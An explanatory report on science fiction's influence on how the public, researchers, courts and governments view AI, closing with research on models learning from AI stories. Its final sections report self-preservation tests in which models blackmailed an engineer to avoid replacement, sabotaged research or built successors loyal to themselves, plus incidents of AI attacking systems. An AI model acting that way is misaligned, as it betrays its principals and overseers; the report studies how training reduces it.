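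In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more willing to see two technologies developed that exist only in fiction, copying a human mind into a computer and altering other planets so that people can live on them. Support for copying minds rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale with each step up a four-step scale of viewing, or nearly a full point between people who rarely watched and people who watched almost every day. For altering planets, the difference was about half a point. The result for copying minds is surprising because fiction about it can be very dark. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology, people keep copied minds imprisoned as servants.

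Watching more films and television in general made no such difference, which favours the genre version of the theory over the original. But support for altering planets was more strongly associated with following science news than with watching science fiction. Viewers who felt absorbed in science fiction were also more supportive of altering planets, and absorption appeared to explain much of the link between viewing and support. That result needs some caution because the survey scored everyone who rarely watched science fiction as not absorbed at all, so its measure of absorption was partly a measure of viewing.

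Respondents answered the survey only once, so the results don't show whether excitement about life on Mars came before or after watching films about it. Someone already excited by the idea has a good reason to watch them.

### Asking the same people twice

To address part of this problem, Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of the same Americans again six months later, in September and October 2020. Both times, people said how far they supported developing AI, paying for AI research with public money, and banning AI. The researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition) to 4 (strong support). They could then see whether the views of people who had reported watching a lot of science fiction at the start moved in a different direction from everyone else's.

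People who watched science fiction nearly every day showed no clear shift towards support or opposition compared with people who rarely watched it. Allowing for sampling error, the difference was somewhere between a tenth of a point towards opposition and a quarter of a point towards support, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. People who followed technology news nearly every day became more supportive, by about 0.3 points compared with those who rarely followed it.

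Viewing did seem to matter when combined with other habits. The table shows how much different kinds of people would support AI at the second interview, according to the researchers' model.

| | Rarely watch science fiction | Watch it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follow technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follow technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talk about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
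| Regularly talk about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science fiction fans who followed the news were unusually favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology were unusually opposed. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive, helped fans dismiss the frightening machines as exaggerated. Conversation may have had the opposite effect if people preferred to talk about the frightening ones. These are guesses, since the survey didn't record what anyone watched or said. Many fans presumably do both, so the two patterns would partly cancel out. These patterns and a similar one for news and conversation together explained less than 1% of the variation in people's views.

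Six months is a short time to look for a process that is supposed to take years. A fan who had watched hostile computers since childhood might have formed a settled opinion long before 2020, and would appear in the study as unchanged. The study does show that another half-year of viewing made little difference on average.

Older evidence suggests a link but doesn't explain it. Nader, Toprac and colleagues, in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), used focus groups and an online survey of the American public, and found that people's knowledge of AI was patchy. *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,222 people answered that survey, and that their beliefs about AI in entertainment were significantly related to their beliefs about real AI. This means the relationship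 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show how strong the relationship was. The influence could also run in either direction, since people who already distrust AI may remember HAL more readily than Data when asked what AI is like in films.

Santos and colleagues asked 121 people whether science fiction had influenced their views of AI. Of these, 113 said it had to some degree, and 16 called the influence extreme. But the researchers had recruited through online forums about science fiction and AI and through their own contacts, and 41 of the participants had doctorates. People are also bad at judging what has influenced them. The Hungarian students who denied any influence and then talked about films may be an example. Most of the 121 expected AI to be good for their own lives, so if fiction had shaped their views, it had not made most of them pessimistic.

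### Killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, two American political scientists, tested whether reminders of science fiction affect opinions about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using film villains to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter's survey experiment, published in full in 2018 and described in their article for Good Authority, used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Half of the sample gave their views on the weapons after saying which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction. The other half gave their views first.

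Neither reminding people of the films nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference to the sample as a whole. Carpenter had found the same about the label in an earlier survey, and concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had. When people explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. People generally gave moral and tactical reasons, such as not wanting a machine to make decisions about killing.

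The keenest science fiction viewers were the exception. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, and even more if they had been asked about films first. Being reminded of films therefore seems to have hardened the views of people who had seen many of them. But this result appeared only in a small part of the sample, after the whole sample showed no effect, so it is more likely than most to be a fluke, and another experiment would need to repeat it.

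The researchers also changed only whether people had their past viewing in mind, not what they had watched. The experiment can therefore show the effect of a reminder, but not whether years of watching *The Terminator* made fans more hostile to such weapons, or whether liking stories about rebellious machines and disliking armed ones have a common cause.

Brewer and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by some of their team that paired pictures with descriptions of AI. Some people saw menacing machines from films, including Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, while others saw harmless helper robots. Support for AI was lowest when menacing pictures came with a text about AI getting out of control, and highest when friendly pictures came with a text about social progress. This is a closer test of fiction's influence because the researchers chose what people saw. But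 a still picture is much less than a film, and its effect depended on the accompanying text. A picture of a metal skeleton may therefore add more to readers' alarm when it illustrates an alarming article than when it illustrates a cheerful one.

### Friendly machines

If hostile fictional machines can make people fear AI, friendly ones might make people trust it too much. In TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, points out that an AI character has to be able to talk to the other characters. Such stories reinforce people's existing habit of taking fluent speech as a sign of intelligence. The novelist L. R. Lam worries that people then believe what chatbots tell them without checking. Singler doesn't blame science fiction for this, and neither she nor Lam offers data.

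One experiment randomly assigned people to watch either a whole film about a likeable robot or a different film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 students watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film from the same year about a man who says he has built a time machine. The two groups found their films equally absorbing. They answered questions about robots that care for old people after the film and again about two weeks later.

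The students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots are, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. Their average willingness to use one was 0.16 points higher straight after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, but neither difference was significant. With so few students, the true effect could have been anything from a decrease of a third of a point to an increase of two thirds of a point.

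Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of the robots felt the robots fitted better with their principles, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers assigned only the films at random, so students who already liked robots could have produced the later links in that chain. The measure of clarity also included whether students could name chores a robot might do for an old person, and one group had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot did them.

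This experiment is still the best evidence that watching fiction has some effect. A film gave people a definite picture of a machine that few of them had encountered, and they still had that picture two weeks later. Appel and colleagues suggest that the clearer picture may have put some viewers off, which would help explain why overall willingness barely changed.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other worries

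Critics of AI films often also claim that stories of machine takeover distract people from harm AI is already doing. Some of the experts Chubb interviewed thought so. Vicsek and Pinter have a similar concern, because their students described robot uprisings vividly but had much less to say about biased algorithms or misinformation, especially before ChatGPT.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of an AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with more than 10,000 participants according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation,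 or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about present harms. People remained more concerned about problems like biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments used news-style headlines, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a film, so the result can't be carried over directly to fiction. A headline takes seconds to read and is presented as fact, whereas a film lasts two hours, is presented as invention and may be remembered for decades. Readers could easily miss this limit because Hoes announced the finding by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the result but objects strongly to that phrase. The experiments make it less likely that people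 have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers. If they don't, worry caused by films probably doesn't displace worry about other dangers either.

The result also covers only what individuals feel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, observes that institutions might be distracted even if individuals are not. A regulator has limited staff, and a research fund can't spend the same money on two dangers.

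### Other explanations for the link

Where viewers and non-viewers do differ, their existing tastes may explain it. Suppose 100 people are keen on new technology and 100 are wary of it. If 60 of the keen people and 30 of the wary people watch science fiction, then 67% of viewers are keen on technology, compared with 36% of non-viewers. A survey would find this large difference even if no film had changed anyone's mind. The pattern could just as easily be reversed for stories about killer robots, if worried people seek those out. Controlling for age, education and politics removes only some of these differences in taste.

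The small differences in these surveys could also underestimate fiction's influence. Cultivation researchers look for influence by comparing people who watch a lot with people who watch little. The student who had never seen *The Terminator* but felt influenced by it would count as unexposed. If jokes, news photographs and conversation have carried the film's ideas to nearly everyone, heavy and light viewers could hold similar views because fiction has influenced them all. Comparing viewers with people who had never encountered these ideas would reveal more, but there may be hardly any such people.

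News also shapes beliefs about AI, and in Brewer and colleagues' study it had more influence than fiction. They analysed 114 American news stories about AI from 2020, of which 55% presented it as a tool of social progress and 33% as something that could get out of control. But more of their respondents described AI in terms of danger (13%) than progress (9%), so the public had not simply absorbed the balance of the news. Fiction might explain the gloomier view, but so might distrust of technology companies or a bad experience with an automated phone line.

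People can now also judge AI by using it. In the first set of Vicsek and Pinter's interviews, some students had used nothing more advanced than Apple's Siri, and they often relied mainly on fiction to think about AI. By 2024, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation and jobs. They had also largely stopped assuming that machines could not make art. Some felt that using AI had shown them that the films were exaggerated. Others thought that if a chatbot could already talk this well, the other things in the films might happen too.

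Most of the surveys of viewers and fiction predate this change. In Kelley and colleagues' 2019 survey, people were three times as likely to have learned about AI from films and television as from using it, and that ratio has probably shifted a great deal since.

American surveys in 2024 and 2025 found no improvement in how people saw AI science and AI scientists, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*. If films had caused the public's unease and familiarity cured it, attitudes should have improved as more people used AI. Respondents were most concerned about unintended consequences. This concern could be a lasting effect of fiction, but it is also reasonable after using a chatbot that makes mistakes or reading the news.

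### Data and the Borg

Almost none of this research is about *Star Trek*. When Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 Americans for their first thought about AI, five people mentioned the franchise, compared with 35 who mentioned the Terminator or Skynet and 10 who mentioned HAL or *2001*. A few respondents cited Data as a positive example. In Cave and colleagues' British survey, two people mentioned *Star Trek* and two mentioned *The Terminator*, which is too few to show much.

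Experts and researchers mention Data more readily than the public does. One of Chubb's interviewees called him the standard example of the "Pinocchio story", which the interviewee considered one of Hollywood's two main stories about AI. Appel and colleagues list him among the famous robots from which people may have learned what a humanlike machine is. Neither is evidence about audiences. Pauketat and colleagues' experiments with descriptions of sentient AI come closer, but they didn't use fictional characters.

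Researchers could measure Data's influence fairly easily. They could show some people "The Measure of a Man", others "Descent", in which Data turns on his friends, and a third group an episode in which he hardly appears. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone whether an AI could deserve rights and whether they would trust one. People who had never seen the series would be the most useful participants, because longtime fans have had decades to make up their minds about him.

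The Borg's influence is harder to find in the evidence, partly because researchers rarely ask about the fear they represent. The closest match among Cave and colleagues' eight statements is the idea that AI might enhance our bodies until we become more machine than human. Of the eight, it was the least familiar and the one the fewest people thought likely. The Borg had been on television for thirty years by then, so if they had led the British public to expect that future, they had influenced few people. Still, 38% were concerned when they read about it, nearly three times as many as had heard of it before.

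## Science fiction in the thinking of engineers, courts and governments

Researchers have surveyed thousands of ordinary people about films and AI, but very few AI engineers, judges or officials. Most of the evidence about these groups comes from interviews, speeches and anecdotes. A story can affect them in three ways, which people easily confuse.

| What the story did | What would be different without it | What would show this |
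|---|---|---|
| Changed a decision | The person would have acted differently | Their plans before and after they met the story |
| Supplied vocabulary | They would have needed another name or picture for the same thing | Other people adopting the term or arguing about it |
| Decorated a view they already held | A speech would be a sentence shorter | The argument still works without the reference |

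### What AI researchers read

In Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard's pilot study, *What AI researchers read*, 20 AI researchers in the UK talked about what they read for pleasure. The study identifies six areas in which literature plays a role: what researchers work on, why they chose the field, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the future.

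The clearest example of science fiction changing a decision is in career choice. In Dillon (2022), *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, one interviewee describes Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to work in cognitive robotics, the field of his robot psychologist Susan Calvin. Another was working on network technology when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* came out, and said the team already had its research ideas but the book made them think about a cooler interface. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with human emotion, said Agatha Christie's detective novels had improved her understanding of how people behave.

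Fiction also gives researchers shared references. One major British AI centre named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Dillon sees a risk that such references exclude people who don't know the books. Some researchers bring up *The Terminator* with the public mainly to explain why it doesn't represent their work.

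The sample is small, and people may remember a childhood book more readily than a scholarship or a persuasive teacher. Dillon herself thinks that fiction rarely influences inventions directly and that many of the stories about it doing so are apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for example, proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, not in his fiction, as people often say. She does credit his fiction with inspiring Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, to spend six months trying and failing to design a space elevator. In that case fiction would have changed a decision, although engineers had proposed space elevators before Clarke wrote about one.

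Engineers wanted machines that understood speech before *Star Trek*. Bell Labs built one that recognised spoken digits in 1952, fourteen years before the series began. The *Enterprise*'s talking computer, which is also said to have inspired today's voice assistants, could still have influenced how a particular assistant turned out. To establish that, a designer would have to name a choice they would have made differently without the show. It wouldn't be enough to say that they loved the show or wanted to build something like its computer.

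Computer scientist Mark Riedl, who joined the *Star Trek* convention panel in November 2026, used to rush home from elementary school to watch the reruns. He told Georgia Tech that he had picked the episode "The Ultimate Computer" because software engineers and mathematicians now have the same worry about their jobs as its crew. He contrasted it with *The Next Generation*, where the ship's computer could do most of the crew's work but people have kept human expertise and decision-making, and concluded that society has a choice.

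He doesn't credit the series with influencing any decision in his own research. He used it to explain a current problem to an audience that knew the episodes. He is right that a society could choose as the Federation did, but the series can't show that a real one would, because a drama about a ship that ran itself would have given its actors little to do.

### Musk's two outcomes

Technology founders often talk about the science fiction they love. Nautilus reports that Jeff Bezos cites Banks's Culture novels, in which powerful AIs help run a utopia, and that Elon Musk named SpaceX landing vessels after starships in them. The names are not evidence that the novels influenced how anyone built the vessels.

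In April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026), he told the jury that AI could kill everyone. He said he wanted to avoid a "Terminator outcome" and reach "a Gene Roddenberry outcome, like Star Trek".

*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life. Musk had an interest in how the jury saw OpenAI's origins, so his account needs some caution. Even so, he attributes the decision to found the company to a quarrel, and the films only supply names for what he feared and hoped for. "Star Trek" is not a very exact name for a good outcome, since it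 would also cover the Borg.

The films were also irrelevant to the legal question. The Associated Press' *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney* (2026) reports that two days later, after more talk of *The Terminator* in the courtroom, the judge told both sides to stop discussing AI's dangers to humanity. The jury eventually sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

### Data in an appeals court

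The role of a science fiction reference is easier to identify in a judicial opinion, because judges have to explain their reasons. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a district court upheld the refusal. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, also upheld it in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025.

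Judge Millett, who wrote the opinion, relies on the wording of the Copyright Act of 1976:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and machines can't own property.
- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- An author's widow, widower, children or grandchildren can inherit certain rights.
- An owner has to sign a document to transfer the copyright.
- The Act refers to an author's nationality and home.
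- Joint authors must intend to combine their work.
- Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools.

Millett argues that together these provisions make sense only if authors are human. She doesn't make any one of them a condition of authorship, since a person without children can write a book. The Copyright Office had also formally required a human author since 1973, and she infers that Congress accepted this meaning when it passed the Act in 1976.

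Millett mentions Data only after this argument, when she answers a point about policy. Thaler argued that the rule would discourage creative work by people who build and use AI. Millett replies that people can still claim copyright in works they make with AI's help, and that machines like Thaler's don't respond to economic incentives. She grants that humans might one day build creative machines that do. Her example is Data, who "might be worse than ChatGPT at writing poetry" but is about as intelligent as a human. She quotes a line from the ode to his cat that he recites in a 1992 episode. She writes that Congress and the Copyright Office will have "time enough" to deal with such machines when they arrive.

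Thaler would still lose for the same reasons if Millett's opinion left out the sentences about Data. She had already described in plain words the kind of machine she meant, so she didn't need Data as a label for it either.

Data also doesn't fit the point especially well. Millett was discussing whether a machine would create more if it stood to gain financially, and a machine's intelligence doesn't determine that. Data writes about his cat with no prospect of royalties. The *Voyager* episode "Author, Author" (2001) is a closer legal parallel. In it, a publisher argues that the holographic Doctor has no rights over a novel he wrote. The arbitrator declines to rule that the Doctor is a person but decides that he counts as an artist and can control his work. "The Measure of a Man" is less relevant because its hearing decides whether Data is property and doesn't address whether he can own property.

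According to Mostly IP History's *Some initial thoughts on the DC Circuit's rejection of AI authorship* (2025), the reference to Data's poem attracted some attention, but lawyers would probably quote another line, in which Millett explains that the author must be the person who created, operated or used the AI. On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without explanation to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

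### Terminators and droids in the military

American defence officials also borrow from films. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Reynolds (2023) calls these borrowings "rhetorical repertoires", which officials use to explain the stakes, risks and uses of military AI. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior US military officer, talked about the "Terminator conundrum". He asked how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines made faster decisions, even if they were bad ones.

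Selva and Work both used vocabulary from *The Terminator*, but to express different worries. Selva worried partly about whether people could understand such a machine at all, while Work worried about losing a race to build one. The films give at least as good a reason to fear one's own machines as an enemy's, since Skynet attacks the side that built it. Because *The Terminator* can illustrate either worry, it probably didn't determine which one each man had.

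Vocabulary can still influence later decisions. Reynolds worries that people who imagine an enemy with Terminators will conclude that the United States has to build weapons faster. They may also overlook less dramatic systems that already affect who lives and dies, such as software that processes data and helps choose targets. He cites research that found that fiction directly influenced Cold War policy, but he doesn't trace any decision by Selva or Work to a film.

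Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people who hadn't seen military AI at work thought of it as science fiction, and that they needed to believe it was real. In his view, the association with films made AI harder to take seriously. Campaigners against "killer robots" are accused of exploiting the same association to make people take AI more seriously.

The armed forces also take names from fiction. In December 2020 the US Air Force flew a spy plane with an AI co-pilot called ARTUµ, after the *Star Wars* droid R2-D2. The name made the system sound more like an assistant than it was. Konaev points out in *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here* that R2-D2 only helps to repair and navigate a spacecraft, while ARTUµ was the mission commander and had the final say over the plane's sensors and navigation.

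The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) published in January includes a simulation project called "Ender's Foundry". Breaking Defense identifies the name as a reference to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins what he believes is a training exercise, then learns that he has been commanding a real fleet and has wiped out another species. Somebody at the department evidently knew the book, but armies ran simulations long before it existed. The choice is still unsettling, because later that year Mythos 5 attacked real systems after testers told it that it was in a simulation.

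### Officials and legislators in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026 Musk welcomed Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, to a SpaceX site in Texas and said, "We want to make Star Trek real," according to The Spectator Australia. IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026) reports that Hegseth repeated the phrase and gave a Vulcan salute. He also promised to put the world's leading AI models on every network in his department, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Wants To Make 'Star Trek' Real*.

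Hegseth was on what he called his "Arsenal of Freedom" tour. Farivar's *Musk and Hegseth vow to "make Star Trek real"* (2026) notes that this is also the title of a 1988 *Next Generation* episode about an AI weapons system that destroys an entire civilisation. Neither Musk nor Hegseth seemed to remember the episode. In ScheerPost's *The Military's AI Strategy Threatens Everything We Love* (2026), the science fiction scholar Gerry Canavan says there could hardly be a more "anti-Trek" idea than a military that puts AI first. The use of *Star Trek* here was decorative, since following the episode's lesson would have led to more caution.

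Members of Congress also refer to science fiction when they discuss AI. At a meeting on AI in April 2026, Representative Eric Burlison called a company's automated factories "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen". He later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an interest that need not have come from science fiction. At the same meeting, Representative Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". His question need not have come from fiction either, since many of the members had been worrying about Mythos, which Anthropic had recently restricted because of its hacking ability.

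In Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, from May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz argues for light regulation and for beating China. The article also reports that he had asked Musk about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity". By September 2026 he was calling AI "scary stuff" and hoping for progress on a bill to address catastrophic risks. The image of killer robots can't explain this change on its own, because he already knew it when he favored light regulation.

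Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the new urgency in Congress to a public warning from a departing Anthropic researcher. Senators were also demanding information from OpenAI about an incident in which hundreds of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner suggests that people turn to fictional examples of advanced AI because real ones are scarce. If he is right, politicians should rely less on films as real incidents accumulate. The response in Congress in September 2026 fits that prediction, but a handful of quotations is too little evidence to confirm it.

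### President Biden and the Entity

The best-known recent claim that a film influenced AI policy concerns President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David with his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. In a report carried by Fortune (2023), Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

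Two days later, Fortune wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed hadn't said that, and his remark suggests Biden was already worried.

Biden would probably have signed much the same order without seeing the film, because he had plenty of other reasons to act. The Independent reports that in the months before the order he discussed AI twice with his science advisers, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned industry leaders about what the technology could do. Modern Diplomacy (2023) mentions that he had seen a deepfake video of himself. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports that the order required safety and security standards and introduced consumer protections. A film about a murderous AI might make someone want the standards, but it has little to do with protecting consumers.

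The anecdote would be stronger if a record from before the screening showed that Biden had planned to do less, or if he had afterwards asked for a new measure that none of his advisers had proposed. Most anecdotes of this kind lack such a record. They also reach the public selectively, because aides have no reason to tell reporters about a film that made no difference. The Entity may have made Biden more impatient to act, but that effect is hard to detect because his staff were already arranging meetings on the subject.

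## What AI models learn from stories about AI

Text about films like *Dead Reckoning* also reaches AI models, because developers train them on much of what people have put online, including plot summaries, scripts, reviews and fan encyclopedias. Biden was already worried about AI when he saw the film, but a model starts with no plans or opinions of its own, so the stories in its training text could affect it far more than the film affected him.

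### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers make a chatbot in two main stages. The first, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a vast body of text. A model that has processed enough writing about *2001* will predict "do that" after HAL's words "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't". It also learns broader patterns, such as how a film computer tends to react when someone tries to disconnect it.

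The second stage, post-training, shapes this predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, and then usually let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones. They can cover only a small part of what users will ask, so they rely on the assistant's good behavior carrying over to new situations.

In an unfamiliar situation, a model might fall back on its pretraining and act like the AIs in that text. If those AIs mostly lie to their makers and fight to stay switched on, the model could do the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

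The idea that AI models learn from stories about AI complicates the case against treating fiction as evidence. A hostile machine in a story shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the danger if writers would have invented it whether or not real AI was dangerous. But if developers train a real machine on the story, it may come to behave like the fictional one, which would make the writer right even without any knowledge of AI.

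### The blackmail tests

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or threatening to expose the affair, and it usually made the threat.

Anthropic ran scenarios like this on 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures don't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, where it would have other ways to respond.

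Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was to have results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario written for that purpose is a lot like a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers might continue it as one.

### Why Claude did it

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic considered three possible causes of the behaviour. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have encouraged it by accident. It might have spilled over from other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities. Or safety training might have left a gap, which Claude filled with what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. They now think this gap is largely responsible.

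When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which Claude had no tools, whereas in the blackmail test Claude was reading and sending emails by itself. The researchers later added descriptions of tools to some of the training chats. The tools were no use for answering the requests, but Claude's behaviour in the tests improved faster than with the plain chats.

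Another experiment changed only the AI's name in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, and significantly more often when it was called something else. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that safety training had attached good conduct to the character of Claude, and that the model behaved worse outside that character. The result shows that the model's conduct depends on which character it is playing, but it doesn't show where the other characters' behavior comes from.

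The researchers also gave several versions of a smaller model further post-training and found that its behaviour kept improving. They take this as a sign that post-training didn't cause the problem. This is reasonable evidence against the first possibility but weaker evidence against the second, because the experiment used only training tasks aimed at harmlessness, and the suspicion was about training for other abilities.

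Instrumental convergence is another possible explanation, since a model with a goal has a reason to prevent its own replacement, whatever it has read. Some of the models' reasoning fits this. One model, instructed to serve American interests, argued that decommissioning would permanently end its ability to do so. But researchers have been publishing this kind of argument online since at least 2008, so a model could have learned it in pretraining. Both explanations could be true of the same model.

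### Training on better stories

If Claude's expectations about AI came from text, different text might change them. Kutasov and colleagues used a model to write stories about an AI that acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The stories were clearly fictional and weren't about blackmail. They totaled 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels.

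The researchers trained a model that had only been pretrained on the stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model that was not trained on the stories. The model trained on stories misbehaved significantly less in tests where it could, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research. Neither model could have learned about the blackmail study from pretraining, which ended before Anthropic published it.

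A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In many of these stories, an AI showed good "mental health", for example by staying calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration described its reasoning and state of mind. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

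Other kinds of training worked at least as well. The percentages below are averages over three tests, so they aren't comparable with the 65% and 19%.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those scenarios, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
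| Chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the advice chats, which were not stories about AI, the user has to decide what to do, and Claude explains which choice is better and why.

Stories about good AIs might make Claude less likely to blackmail people even if stories about bad AIs played no part in the original problem, so an improvement wouldn't show what caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to control what a model is trained on from the beginning.

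### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues did this by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny compared with the leading chatbots. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary web text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's artificial documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

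The models then answered questions that offered an AI two courses of action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the designing AI's own goals. The artificial documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for another 1,503 questions, to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

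The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. For the last column, the researchers had also given the models standard post-training and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model learned from | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Questions with matching documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
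| Web text without most AI material | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The first two rows are the best evidence that existing writing about AI can make a model behave worse, since removing that writing reduced bad choices on both sets of questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and persisted after post-training.

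The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret. They raised the rate of bad choices by only six points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the held-out ones. After post-training, the model trained on them made better choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

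Timing seems to matter too. When the researchers added the bad examples only after most of the pretraining, bad choices rose to between 67% and 74% on the matching questions and to at least 60% on the held-out ones. After post-training, these models still made bad choices about 42% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. So bad examples can do lasting harm, though the main experiment found none. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs, so some of the odder differences may be due to chance.

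The models also had to answer each question with just a letter, A or B. A model that picks the honest option on a multiple-choice question might act differently when given an email account to use, and these models were too small for anyone to test that.

### Whether science fiction is to blame

Neither study separated science fiction from other writing about AI. The filter that Tice and colleagues used removed every document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet. It also removed documents that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and those in which a word such as "robot" appeared along with one such as "dangerous". It removed about 9% of the pretraining text, including a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University. The artificial documents imitated research papers, news articles and textbooks as well as science fiction and film plots.

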